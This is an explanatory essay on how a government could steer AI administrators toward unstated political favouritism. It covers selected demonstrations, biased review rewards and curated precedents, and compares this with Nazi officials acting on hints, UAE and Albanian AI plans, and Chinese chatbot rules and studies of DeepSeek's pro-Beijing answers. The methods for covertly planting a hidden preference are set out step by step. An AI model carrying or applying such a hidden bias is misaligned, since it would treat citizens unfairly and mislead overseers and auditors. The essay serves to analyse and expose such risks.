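# Instilling unstated political priorities in AI administrators through training data instead of written rules

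## How an AI official could be steered without written orders

An AI administrator is an AI system that makes or prepares official decisions, such as those on permits, inspections or benefits. Governments direct such systems with written rules, but training data also shapes how a language model behaves. Whoever chooses that data can influence how the system treats people without writing down the intended treatment. Rulers who want officials to favour allies or punish critics have often avoided saying so on paper, and training data may let them do the same with AI administrators. No publicly documented case combines a ruler, an AI administrator and a priority that the ruler deliberately left unstated, so the evidence has to come from cases that share some of those features.

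In an invented country, a permit office handles applications to open shops, extend houses and hold street markets. An AI administrator checks each file against the building code and either issues a decision or drafts one for an official to sign. Many files are borderline because a page of the site plan is missing or the code allows more than one reading. The ruler wants members of the governing party to win these cases. The law forbids this and foreign lenders are watching, so the ruler will not put the wish in writing. Applicants do not state their party membership on the form, but they do list the local associations that support their project, and the party runs several of them.

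An unstated priority is a preference that a ruler wants applied but has not put into any written rule or instruction. Leaving it unwritten gives the ruler deniability, because the available evidence does not prove that the ruler wanted the outcome.

### The ruler's problem with officials

With human staff, the ruler faces what economists call a principal-agent problem. The ruler (the principal) gives work to a permit officer (the agent) who has read the file, and so knows things the ruler doesn't, and who has aims of their own. The officer may want a bribe, a quiet life or the respect of other engineers, and any of these can lead to a decision the ruler would not have chosen. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) groups the difficulties under information asymmetry, discretionary authority and loyalty. The conventional remedies are to reward agents for good results, monitor them and penalize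 them when they stray.

Hiring loyal people tends to mean giving up some competence, so it is a harder fix than it looks. According to Gehlbach's *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin built the first formal model of this trade-off in autocracies. In their model, a capable deputy is risky because he can better judge which plots against the ruler will succeed, so a weak ruler settles for a mediocre one. Gehlbach, Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja instead model a deputy who can try to take over himself and a ruler who chooses whether to have a deputy at all. An incompetent ruler, or one whose office brings very large spoils, recruits nobody to a stable position. Gehlbach's example is Idi Amin in Uganda. Rulers who do recruit generally avoid both the least and the most competent candidates, which is how Gehlbach interprets Stalin's reliance on Vyacheslav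 Molotov. Kemal Atatürk could risk a deputy as able as İsmet İnönü because he was so able himself. In a later model, Egorov and Sonin add that repression raises the stakes for the ruler, which pushes him further towards choosing loyalty over competence.

These models describe people close to a ruler, who could stage a coup. A permit clerk could not, but choosing one involves a similar trade-off between loyalty and competence. A party stalwart will favour party members without being asked, but may not be able to read a structural drawing. An engineer who can read it has other job offers and a professional reputation to lose, and so is less likely to favour them.

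Leaving the priority unstated makes the ruler's problem worse. An officer who has only heard that the office should "remember who built this country" has to guess what that means. Some officers will keep applying the code evenly. Others will go too far and refuse a permit to a famous critic in a way that reaches the newspapers, or sell permits to friends and call it loyalty. The ruler can hardly punish any of them for disobeying an order that nobody gave, and cannot easily tell a misunderstanding from a refusal. Vagueness makes obedience difficult but also protects the ruler, because there is no agreed text to check an officer's actions against. Unstated priorities can still work on a terrible scale, as they did when officials in Nazi Germany acted on hints.

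An AI administrator changes some of this. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, observe that even dictators rely on civil servants and soldiers, which spreads power through a society. They argue that advanced AI could end this reliance, because a ruler could replace staff with systems loyal to one person, either openly or in secret. Their analysis concerns systems that surpass top human experts, which a permit office does not need. But their point that an entire AI workforce could derive from a few compromised systems also applies to much less capable software. If every desk in the permit office runs the same model, a ruler who shapes that model shapes the decisions made at every desk. The model also lacks the personal ties that can influence a human official, such as a relative in the building trade.

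A ruler who uses AI officials still faces the principal-agent problem. Kolt argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work well on AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. His concern is whether agents can pursue the goals set for them reliably, safely and ethically, but a ruler with a corrupt goal faces the same difficulty. The ruler cannot interpret a model's internal workings any better than a citizen can. The ruler also relies on engineers, contractors and perhaps a foreign vendor to train the model, and each has their own aims and must either receive the order or guess it. Part of the principal-agent problem therefore moves from the officials who handle permits to the people who prepare the training data.

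### How a language model learns

A language model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn text into probabilities for what comes next. Developers usually build one in stages.

In pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it assigns a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, and the training procedure calculates a penalty of −log *p*. Using natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 0.11 for a probability of 0.9. The procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty. After a vast number of these steps, the model can continue almost any kind of text, including permit decisions, but nobody has yet trained it for a particular job.

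Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and it can use the same calculations as the earlier training. For the permit office, developers might assemble a few thousand finished files, each an application followed by the decision, and train the model to produce the decision. Each file is then a demonstration, which is a training example that shows the wanted behaviour without describing or explaining it.

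Reinforcement trains a model by scoring its answers. The model writes several decisions on the same application, and a human rater, another model or a formula gives each a score, called the reward. In a common form of the method, training then makes decisions that scored above the average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. Scoring only requires ranking some decisions above others, so nobody has to write the ideal decision in advance.

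None of these stages stores a rule that a reader could later look up. Training on the permit files slightly changes many weights, and no single weight means "favour the party".

### Examples, rewards and precedents

Suppose the ruler's staff choose demonstrations in which officers approved nine in ten borderline files with support from a party-run association, but only five in ten otherwise similar files without it. The penalty −log *p* is lowest on average when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the examples. A model that fits these files closely will therefore give approval a probability of about 0.9 when the association's name appears and about 0.5 when it does not. Each decision can still carry a lawful reason. For example, if an applicant leaves out a page of the site plan, the code lets the officer either ask for the page or refuse the application as incomplete, and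 in the demonstrations officers asked party-backed applicants for the page but refused the others.

The method works only if something in the file correlates with party membership. Otherwise, a model that fits the data can learn only the pooled approval rate, not the political priority. Here, the association's name does this. An address, an employer or a surname could also work, but with more mistakes.

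Rewards could instill the same priority without any chosen examples. The model might earn one point when its decision stands and nothing when the ministry's review board reverses it, a seemingly reasonable measure of quality. Party appointees sit on the board. They reverse 60% of refusals to party-backed applicants and 5% of approvals, so on a borderline file a refusal earns 0.4 points on average and an approval 0.95. For everyone else they reverse 40% of approvals and 5% of refusals, so an approval earns 0.6 and a refusal 0.95. Training for the higher score pushes the model towards approving party-backed applicants and refusing others. This can happen without the engineers knowing that the board is biased.

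An authority can also steer an AI official through curated precedent, meaning past decisions it selects as examples for future ones. Suppose honest officers once approved half of all borderline applications, regardless of who supported them. A panel now picks 200 of those decisions for an official collection. It takes 100 party-backed files, of which 80 were approved, and 100 others, of which 30 were approved. The records are authentic, and each decision was fair when made. The office can fine-tune the model on the collection or, without changing the weights, have the model look up the closest precedents for each new file. In the second case, a visitor could read every precedent and still miss the tilt, because it comes from the decisions the panel left out.

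Each channel has an innocent explanation. The staff wanted well-reasoned files, the engineers wanted decisions that survive review, and the panel wanted clear cases. These explanations may be true of most of the people involved.

The ruler's office could instead give the model a written instruction, either in a published policy or in the system prompt, which is text the operator places before every conversation to direct the model. A single sentence would be enough, such as "approve borderline applications from party members." The model would probably follow it more consistently than a pattern it had to extract from thousands of files, unless the vendor had trained it to refuse such orders. The office could also change the sentence in a minute if the ruler fell out with a faction of the party. But because the order would be in writing, a disgruntled engineer could photograph it, a court could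 demand it, and an applicant might coax the model into repeating it. A vaguer instruction, such as "give due weight to civic contribution," would protect the ruler better, but the model would have to guess what it meant, which was also a problem for the human officers.

A ruler who steers an AI official through training data instead of written orders gains deniability but loses some control. How much depends on whether the model learns the intended pattern, a cruder one or something nobody had in mind. The ruler could find out by testing the model on mock applications that differ only in party ties, which is hard to do discreetly with human staff. But a folder of such tests, with "correct" answers that favour the party, comes close to being the written order the ruler was trying to avoid. A careful ruler might therefore skip the tests and accept not knowing whether the model learned the priority.

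### Behaviour, reason and proof

People who discuss a case like the permit office can easily run together three questions that need different evidence.

Anyone with enough access to the model can measure whether it behaves as the ruler wanted. An investigator could submit a thousand pairs of applications, each pair identical except for the association named, and compare the approval rates. A large gap would show that the association's name affects the model's decisions.

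It is harder to establish whether the model has inferred the intended reason, because "favour the party" and "favour files with a letter from these associations" predict the same decisions on nearly every training file. They differ in unusual cases, such as an expelled party member who can still get a letter from a friend at the association, or a loyal member whose district has no association. A model that learned only about letters would approve the first application and might refuse the second, which is the reverse of what the ruler wanted. The difference matters even more when the office gives the model new work. A model that learned the general preference might apply it to safety inspections or an opposition newspaper's lease without having seen examples of either, while a model that learned only about letters would have no such preference to apply. Saying that a model inferred a reason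 here means that the reason best explains its decisions on new cases, whether or not the model could state it.

Another question is whether an outsider can prove that the ruler wanted the result, which neither of the other answers settles. The old officers may have favoured party members on their own initiative, and the engineers may have trained on the whole archive because it was the only one available, without the ruler ever considering the matter. The paired applications would reveal the same gap as if the ruler had planned it. Conversely, a leaked message might prove that the ruler asked for a tilted training set, even though the training failed and the model treats everybody alike. An alignment audit, which examines a trained model for hidden objectives or behaviours, might find the preference in the permit office's model, but the weights don't record who wanted it there.

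The ruler can therefore deny ordering the favouritism even after it is discovered, by admitting that the office favours party members, expressing regret, and blaming the training data.

### Two governments that are handing work to AI

How soon hidden steering could matter depends on how much governments let AI systems decide. The United Arab Emirates and Albania have made two of the most prominent commitments to do this. Neither is known to have secretly steered its systems, and both have announced far more than their systems do.

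In April 2026 the UAE Cabinet announced that AI agents, systems that pursue goals and make decisions with limited supervision, would deliver half of government services within two years. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, the prime minister and ruler of Dubai, wrote that AI "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time", in a post quoted in The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* (2026). The Media Line's *UAE Moves To Put AI Agents at the Center of Government* listed faster permit processing as a possible use and reported that the government rolled out early agents for public services at a retreat for more than 400 ministers and senior officials.

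It is still unclear what "half" means. Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at the company Reem Finance, told Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* that the target is achievable if it covers AI-assisted services, especially simple ones in high volume. He thought that trust, governance and accountability still constrained fully autonomous decisions in complex areas. Officials have used more modest language than the prime minister. When more than 100 of them met in August to launch the programme's strategy and policy part, Huda Al Hashimi said "Human leads, AI enables", according to *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026).

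According to *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026), by late November the Cabinet had approved a strategy and a common platform called FedAI, on which ministries can build and run agents without each setting up its own system. Seventeen partners had joined, including Microsoft and Google Cloud. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) also shows that the 50% figure was still a target. The announcements don't reliably establish how many decisions agents now make without an official's approval. The platform still matters because, if ministries come to share models and examples as well as infrastructure, a single choice about the training material could affect many offices.

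Albania's case is more famous but, so far, smaller. Its government presents an AI system called Diella as a virtual minister with a mission to fight corruption in public procurement, the state's buying of goods and works. In March 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama promised AI procurement by the end of 2026, with no human contact in 95% of the process, as A2 CNN's *From zero capacity, procurement with 360-degree artificial intelligence* (2025) reported. A year later he wanted the work complete in 2027, according to NOA's *Anëtarësimi në BE/ Rama* (2026). At a 2026 press conference published by the Albanian Government, he said that experts had written 450 pages of technical specifications, that the World Bank had just cleared them, and that the state was ready to start building. In November he announced that a second system, Gjoni, would "soon appear" alongside Diella, as Albeu's *After “Diella,”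 “Gjoni” is created* reported. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* described work on the new procurement system as only beginning.

Under the plan, Diella would collect data on businesses from more than 40 public registries, and Rama's list of tasks also includes drafting specifications and evaluating offers. In another speech that the Albanian Government published, Rama said the competent commission would still make the final decision, "based on all the information provided by Diella". A person would still sign every contract, but if the commission relies on Diella's evaluation of the bids, Diella will already have made much of the decision. An AI administrator can therefore bias decisions even if it only prepares them.

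It then matters politically who builds such a system. The agency that created Diella is under investigation over rigged tenders, according to the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists whose report 24 Orë's *OCCRP* relayed. The investigation does not prove that the agency is guilty or that anyone tampered with Diella.

Rama's answer to sceptics who say that algorithms can be manipulated is that every step will be traceable and anyone with a complaint will be able to check the process by hand. That would guard against a lost document or a miscalculated score, but it would be less effective against a preference the system had learned from its training examples. A losing bidder who checked the file might find a lawful reason at each step, much as a refused applicant at the permit office would, and would have to compare hundreds of other bidders'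 files to see the pattern.

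## Nazi Germany and the missing written order

Historians have never found a signed order from Adolf Hitler for the extermination of the Jews, yet they hold him responsible for it. Their work on how the killing went ahead without one bears on whether officials will carry out a ruler's unwritten wish and whether the ruler can deny it afterwards. Nothing a permit office does compares with these crimes. The parallel is limited to how officials worked out what Hitler wanted and how other people later proved it.

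### Working towards the Führer

The best-known description of the process comes from a routine speech recounted in the London Review of Books' *Hopping in His Matchbox*. On 21 February 1934, a year after Hitler took power, state secretary Werner Willikens told agriculture officials from all over Germany that the Führer could hardly dictate everything he meant to achieve, and complained that too many people still waited for instructions. He said everyone had a duty to "work towards the Führer along the lines he would wish". Anyone who made mistakes would notice soon enough, he said, and anyone who judged well might one day suddenly receive legal confirmation of his work.

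Ian Kershaw's *Working Towards the Führer* (1993) explains Nazi government through the phrase in its title. Stalin sent out a stream of letters and directives and chaired the important committees, whereas Hitler mostly stayed out of civilian administration and rarely wrote anything down. Kershaw counts only one major policy document that Hitler wrote himself between 1933 and 1945, a 1936 memorandum on the economy. Hitler at first gave copies to two people, and his economics minister was not one of them. His other directives were sporadic and cryptic, and an intermediary usually passed them to the ministries by word of mouth. A former adjutant recalled getting decisions on important matters without Hitler ever asking to see the file.

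Kershaw attributes this arrangement partly to Hitler's dislike of office work and partly to his position, since a leader whom followers treated as infallible had to keep his distance from quarrels and unpopular measures. Kershaw does not think Hitler designed it so that he could deny things later, but it left few papers with Hitler's name on them. Even the programme to kill mentally ill and disabled people, which had killed more than 70,000 by mid-1941, was authorised by a few lines typed on Hitler's private headed paper, because he had ruled out a law or decree.

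Party offices, ministries and the SS, the organisation that ran much of the terror, competed to fill in what the directives left out. Loyalty to Hitler counted for more than rank, so an official could advance by acting early and invoking his name. After Germany annexed parts of Poland, Hitler told his regional party chiefs there that he asked only that they announce, after ten years, that their territories were completely German. Albert Forster in West Prussia and Arthur Greiser in the Warthegau were rivals, and each tried to report success first, although Hitler allegedly did not want such a race. In May 1942 Greiser proposed killing 35,000 Poles with incurable tuberculosis. Others objected that the killings would be hard to keep secret and thought Hitler should decide. Greiser answered that he did not believe the Führer "needs to be asked again", since Hitler had already told him to deal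 with the Jews as he judged best.

On Kershaw's account, officials guessing at Hitler's wishes tended toward harsh readings rather than mild ones, because his authority covered almost any initiative that fitted his broad aims, however brutal, unless it was badly timed or harmed the regime. Officials therefore risked little by going too far, but might fall behind a rival if they held back. No institution could restrain them (the cabinet had stopped meeting by early 1938), and aims such as racial purity had no natural limit.

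Many people who helped did not share those aims. Kershaw includes businessmen who ruined competitors by casting doubt on their "Aryan" ancestry, and neighbours who settled scores by denouncing each other to the Gestapo, the secret police. They advanced Hitler's goals whether or not they had thought about what he wanted. An observer could not have distinguished them from believers by their conduct alone.

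### How much Hitler had to decide

The lack of a written order also fed a long dispute over how the genocide came about. Intentionalist historians argue that Hitler had long aimed to destroy the Jews and steered policy to that end. Functionalists put more weight on how the regime worked. In their view, rival agencies responded to wartime crises with increasingly extreme measures and arrived at mass murder without following a plan made years before. The German functionalist historian Hans Mommsen called this "cumulative radicalisation".

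Intentionalists can cite Hitler's speech of 30 January 1939, in which he told the Reichstag, the German parliament, that another world war would bring "the annihilation of the Jewish race in Europe". In a passage reproduced by the World Holocaust Forum, the judges at Nuremberg connected this threat with the later "final solution", though they dated the plans for it to the summer of 1941. Functionalists can reply that the threat does not show that he had a plan, and that before the war the regime mainly tried to drive Jews out of Germany. Initiatives like Greiser's also fit the functionalist account well.

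Subordinates' initiative is a weaker explanation for the mass shootings in the occupied Soviet Union. In an expert report written for a London libel trial and published by the Irving Trial Archive, Peter Longerich denied that it could explain the murder of Jewish civilians there. He saw a systematically planned policy, reflected in the orders to the army, the SS and the police.

Kershaw draws on both camps. He calls Hitler the linchpin of the regime and describes how his speeches and briefings repeatedly set a barbaric tone, but he thinks others supplied most of the momentum. For example, Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, instigated the pogrom of November 1938, and Hitler expressly approved it. Kershaw also cites research by Dieter Rebentisch showing that Hitler intervened in civilian affairs far more than historians once thought, though usually when a favoured subordinate had prompted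 him.

The dispute is largely about who initiated the actions. That matters less for responsibility, because a ruler who names the goal, approves what subordinates do to reach it and keeps them in their posts has authorised their actions, whoever thought of them first. But holding the ruler responsible on these grounds still requires evidence that the ruler knew and approved.

### How a court weighed the evidence

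The London trial depended partly on that point. David Irving, a British writer on the Third Reich, had sued the American historian Deborah Lipstadt and her publisher, Penguin Books, over a book that called him a Holocaust denier who distorted evidence. According to the book, he was best known for claiming that Hitler did not know about the "final solution". English law required the defendants to prove their statements were true, according to the encyclopedia entry *Irving V. Lipstadt*, so their experts presented the evidence to a judge sitting without a jury.

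Charles Gray (2000), the judge in *Irving v. Penguin Books Limited, Deborah E. Lipstadt*, had to decide whether Irving had treated the evidence as an objective historian would. He stressed that it was not his job to decide what had happened in Nazi Germany, but he still had to go through the evidence document by document.

Of all the killings, the shootings were the most clearly linked to Berlin. The Einsatzgruppen, the killing squads in the occupied East, sent regular reports to the capital. One report from December 1942 listed 363,112 Jews as "executed", and Irving accepted that Hitler had probably seen it. He also accepted that the squads and the army units helping them had shot between 500,000 and 1.5 million people, many of them Jews, and that Hitler had sanctioned the killings. Gray thought Irving was right to concede this, and added that a programme that took so many men at a critical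 stage of the war would surely have required Hitler's approval.

Hitler's part in the gassing was harder to establish. Few documents survive from the Operation Reinhard camps, which the Nazis set up in occupied Poland to kill Jews, so the court had to consider several kinds of indirect evidence:

- **Minutes.** In April 1943 Hitler pressed Miklós Horthy, the leader of Hungary, over the Hungarian Jews. Gray gave weight to the minutes because the officials who took them had no reason to disguise what they heard, and he considered them powerful evidence of genocidal intentions.
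- **Diaries.** Goebbels often lied in his diary, so Gray read the entry for 27 March 1942 against the events around it. He rejected Irving's claim that Goebbels had hidden the truth about the death camps from Hitler.
- **Speeches.** Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, spoke with remarkable frankness about the murder of the Jews in three speeches in 1943 and 1944. Gray found in two of them "powerful evidence" that Hitler had ordered it.
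- **Chain of command.** Himmler's calendar showed that he met Hitler regularly while he was supervising the camps. At the Wannsee conference of January 1942, where officials discussed the extermination programme, Himmler's deputy Reinhard Heydrich claimed to speak with Hitler's authority.

Gray agreed with Irving that nobody had found an order from Hitler for the gassing, but said he would not have expected one, given the secrecy. He also gave little weight to documents in which Hitler still talked of deporting the Jews to Madagascar, because secrecy required camouflage language. He thought it unreal to suppose that Himmler would have gone ahead without Hitler's authority. He concluded that there were "substantial, even if not wholly irrefutable" reasons to believe that Hitler knew of the gassing, was consulted and approved.

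This kind of reasoning can go wrong, because an investigator who treats a missing order as a sign of secrecy and innocent language as camouflage could make almost any record look incriminating. Gray also had positive evidence, and he did not always choose the incriminating reading. He accepted that a note Himmler made in September 1942 might really have concerned resettlement, and he did not fault Irving for translating a disputed word in another note as "remove" instead of "liquidate".

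On the separate issue of whether the Nazis gassed Jews on a large scale at Auschwitz, the defence expert Robert Jan van Pelt argued from a "convergence" of evidence. Gray conceded that the plans, the photographs and the testimony each had weaknesses, but he found that they supported one another and saw no sign that witnesses had copied each other's stories. Copying would have made the testimony much weaker evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that a piece of evidence is three times as likely to turn up if a claim is true as if it is false. Four independent pieces multiply the odds in favour of the claim by 3⁴, or 81, but if three of them merely repeat the fourth, the odds rise only by a factor of 3.

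Gray found for the defendants, and the Court of Appeal refused Irving permission to appeal in July 2001, according to the Irving Trial Archive's *Irving v Penguin Books & Lipstadt*. Historians had established Hitler's responsibility without a written order, but its absence had given an apologist an argument for more than twenty years.

Favouritism in a permit office would leave much less evidence. A ruler could influence borderline decisions without diverting thousands of men, so the scale of the operation would not suggest that the ruler was involved. The ruler might mention the wish only once, to one person, and never in a speech.

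### Vague orders that invite experiment

Leaders can have respectable reasons for being vague. Yuen Yuen Ang, a political scientist who studies China, sorts the central government's directives into three main types. Black directives clearly authorise something, red ones clearly forbid it, and grey ones are ambiguous about what officials may do. Of 4,923 directives from 1978 to 2017, she classified 23% as grey and 34% as black or red. Most of the rest dealt with logistics. By this count, China's leaders gave clear orders more often than unclear ones, despite their reputation for issuing vague slogans.

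Ang describes how a grey directive affected rural industry in China. In 1979 the central government neither endorsed nor banned enterprises owned by rural collectives, and told local governments to proceed according to local conditions. Some officials tried them cautiously. After the enterprises did well, a black directive endorsed them in 1984, and their number jumped across the country.

Willikens had promised his listeners something similar, that the law would one day confirm the work of those who guessed well. But the Chinese leadership stated its ambiguous instructions in an official document, used them where it did not yet know which policy would work, and set firm limits on other matters. A vague instruction is therefore weak evidence that its author had something to hide. An investigator would also want to know whether the author set limits and which of the resulting initiatives the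 author rewarded.

Officials have to recognise these signals before they can act on them, and so would a model. *CAPC-CG* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a project that includes Ang, tested language models on paragraphs from Chinese directives. It expanded the scheme to five types, separating open encouragement of flexibility from ambiguity and adding a type for heavy pressure. It measured agreement with kappa, which is (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance). A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Agreement among three trained specialists rose from 0.670 to 0.864 after weeks of practice and discussion.

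The models first had to decide whether a paragraph contained a prohibition, some other directive or none. With only written instructions, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, reached a kappa of 0.618 against the experts' labels. A handful of examples raised this to 0.686 at best, and fine-tuning on thousands of labelled paragraphs raised it to 0.841. In this task, examples taught the model distinctions that the instructions had not. A ruler who relied on demonstrations would hope for this result. A newer model might need less help.

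The ruler would face a harder task, though, because experts had labelled every training paragraph with the right answer, and the model only had to name the signal, not act on it. When the fine-tuned model then sorted directives into the finer types, it got 87.5% right, but most of its errors came from confusing open encouragement of flexibility with strategic hedging, which is the kind of signal a ruler who drops hints depends on.

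### What a trained model has and lacks

Nazi officials could act on hints, and leave Hitler room for denial, because they shared much of his outlook, had careers to advance, got quick feedback and put little on paper. An AI administrator has some of the same background knowledge. Its pretraining text may include the ruler's speeches, party newspapers and years of commentary on who belongs to which faction, so it might well connect "remember who built this country" with the governing party. But it would miss a raised eyebrow or the gossip after a meeting, and recognising what the ruler wants would not give it a reason to comply.

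Greiser had such a reason, because he wanted to win Hitler's favour and beat Forster. A model does not compete for promotion. Somebody has to set up its rewards, and it has no rival to outdo between training runs. Competition like that which radicalised Nazi policy could still arise among the people around the model, for instance if ministries or contractors each tried to show the ruler that their system was the most loyal.

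Willikens's listeners could expect to find out quickly when they had guessed wrong. A model with fixed weights cannot learn on its own that the ruler's wishes have changed. If the ruler falls out with a property developer on Monday, a clerk may hear about it by Tuesday, but the model will keep approving the developer's applications until engineers retrain it or someone gives it new context, such as recent speeches or new precedents. For each update, somebody must again choose the material to give it.

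A spoken remark leaves no written record, but training a model requires many files, and the engineers who prepare them could later testify.

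## China's party line in chatbots: data rules, test questions and state media

China's government requires chatbots to respect its political line and publishes rules on the data and tests that companies should use to achieve this. This is the closest real case of a state shaping the politics of AI systems through what they learn. The aim is public, so it is not fully an unstated priority, but companies still have to work out much of the detail. Chinese state media also appear to have influenced American models that Beijing does not regulate. The evidence in both cases covers what chatbots write about politics, not decisions on permits or benefits.

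### What the rules put in writing

The Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, require companies that offer such services to the Chinese public to uphold the "core socialist values". The official list has twelve values, including prosperity, democracy, patriotism and the rule of law. An engineer could not tell from the list how a chatbot should answer someone who asks whether China is a democracy.

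In February 2024, TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which supports the Interim Measures with more detail. A company that files a service with the regulator should assess the service against these requirements and submit a report. The document names 31 safety risks. Its English translators noted that some of them, such as algorithmic bias, are familiar internationally, while guidelines on answering questions about China's political system and history are specific to the country's censored internet. A draft companion standard on training data, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists content that violates the core socialist values as the first risk and discrimination as the second.

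A national standard based on the 2024 document, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), took effect in November 2025. Like its predecessor, it starts with the training data. Before collecting text from a source, such as a website, a company has to check a sample. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", a label that covers 29 of the 31 risks, the company may not use the source. Suppose a foreign newspaper has 1,000 articles online and a checker objects to 60 of them for what they say about the Communist Party. That is 6%, so the company would have to give up the other 940 as well, including any about football. A source at 4% would pass, but the company would still have to filter it with keywords, spot checks or classifiers (models that sort text into categories).

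The 2024 document also barred companies from training on information that the authorities block under China's cybersecurity rules. The 2025 section on data sources has no such clause, but the 5% limit and the filtering could exclude much of the same material.

Further rules cover the people who label examples for safety training. They have to pass an assessment, their instructions should address all 31 risks, and at least one auditor must approve each labelled item.

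Under the 2025 standard, at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be free of all the listed risks. TC260 had already provided for a keyword library and two banks of test questions, one for the content of answers and one for refusals. A company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse every political question, because the model should refuse only questions that are obviously extreme or obviously try to elicit illegal content, and it must answer the rest. The company therefore needs answers to many political questions that a reviewer will accept, and it can train the model to give them.

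The standard has less force than a law. Its code, GB/T, marks it as recommended, and its translators questioned how strictly the authorities could enforce its more demanding parts while Chinese AI companies compete fiercely. But it is meant to support the filing and testing of services, which gives companies a practical reason to follow it.

### What companies have to work out

The 2025 standard suggests, among other measures, that a company keep a bank of questions that can draw risky answers from its model, use them to improve the model and then test it again. The 2024 document told companies to use fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to correct problems they discovered in a running service.

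For example, a user might ask a chatbot why a minister has vanished from public view. The chatbot lists the rumours, and a reviewer marks the answer as a risk. Staff write a replacement that repeats the official announcement, add it to the fine-tuning set with fifty variations, and retest the model. If the new answers pass, the model has learned a political preference from examples, without a written rule about missing ministers.

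A company whose chatbot fails a test knows that an answer was unacceptable but may have to guess why. The reviewer could have objected to the rumours, to the minister's name or to a remark about party discipline, and each explanation would lead to different training examples. A cautious company might train against all three. That would make its chatbot duller, but guessing too narrowly could lead to another failure and delay the launch. In Yuen Yuen Ang's terms for Chinese directives, the instruction to uphold socialist values is black, meaning clear and binding, but its application to a particular question can be grey. Chinese judges face a related task when they learn from model cases selected by the country's highest court.

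Companies that helped draft the two documents may know what officials meant by a phrase, whereas a start-up that did not take part might find out only when its model fails. Baidu and Alibaba Cloud helped draft both documents, and DeepSeek joined them for the second. A research institute of the Ministry of Public Security also took part both times.

This process produces many records, including test questions, labelled answers, auditors' approvals and assessment reports. Outsiders usually have access only to the model, but an investigator who obtained these records could see which answers a company had corrected and in which direction, even where no general rule existed.

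### How DeepSeek's models answer

Some of the clearest recent evidence on DeepSeek comes from the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), for which researchers asked ten models the same political questions in March 2026. The board reviews content decisions on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta, which owns all three, funds the board through a trust but had no part in the research.

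The researchers reached both DeepSeek models through an American cloud service, on computers mainly in the United States, and switched off the service's additional content filters. The system prompt told every model only to be a helpful assistant and to follow the user's instructions exactly. With no hidden instruction or Chinese web filter involved, any lean towards Beijing would have to come from the models themselves.

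Three of the questions asked for a yes or no on whether a leader or institution had done a good job, deserved support or gave people good reasons to protest. When these questions concerned China, all 60 of DeepSeek-V3's answers favoured the authorities, as did 84% of the 56 from DeepSeek-R1. Claude Sonnet 4, from the American company Anthropic, favoured the Chinese authorities in 3% of its answers, and Grok 4 Fast, from Elon Musk's xAI, in 2%. R1 favoured the Turkish authorities in only 2% of its answers about Turkey, so it did not favour all governments. V3 also favoured the Cambodian authorities in 61% of its answers about Cambodia, which China's rules do not obviously explain.

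Refusals differ less clearly between Chinese and American models. When the researchers asked for protest flyers and satirical verse about countries that punish criticism, R1 refused 30% of requests and V3 refused 35%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick also refused 30%. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), which tracked refusals from July to September 2025, lists freedom of speech in China as a sensitive topic for DeepSeek in English and for OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

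A refusal can also have an innocent cause. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) compared answers about political figures and counted some responses as refusals because the model said it did not know the person. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused most often in Arabic, while the GPT and Claude models refused more often in Chinese. If domestic censorship were the only cause, the Chinese models would probably refuse most often in Chinese.

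To separate political caution from caution in general, researchers can compare political requests with other harmful requests of similar severity. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) uses this design with four Chinese models, four American ones and 58 requests of each kind. If P is the refusal rate for political requests and N the rate for the others, the quantity of interest is

(P in Chinese models − P in American models) − (N in Chinese models − N in American models).

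In an invented example, the Chinese models refuse 70% of political requests and 50% of other requests, while the American models refuse 45% and 40%. The gap is 25 percentage points on political requests and 10 on the others, so 15 points of the political gap remain after subtracting the general one. Eight models can be divided into two groups of four in only 70 ways, so even if the real division gives the largest gap of all, a random division would match it one time in 70. Such a small sample can reveal a large difference between the two countries' models, but it could easily miss a modest one.

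### State media in the training data

Chinese regulators do not supervise how OpenAI or Anthropic trains its models, but both companies collect text from the open web, where Chinese state media publish a great deal for free. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) reports six studies of the effect. The team includes Molly Roberts, a political scientist at the University of California San Diego who has long studied Chinese censorship.

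The researchers began with text they could trace to the state: 530,694 newspaper articles based on scripts from the central government, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of Xi Jinping, China's leader. They compared these with nearly 190 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, a public training corpus built from web pages.

To detect copying, the researchers compared pairs of documents and measured how much their five-word sequences overlapped, using cosine similarity. This measure is 0 when the documents share no sequences and 1 when their sequences are the same. If two documents each contain 400 sequences, none repeated, and share 80, their similarity is 80 ÷ 400, or 0.2. They counted 0.2 or higher as a match.

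More than 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the Chinese part of the corpus and about 41 times the number that came from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still take in most of the matching text, which other websites had repeated.

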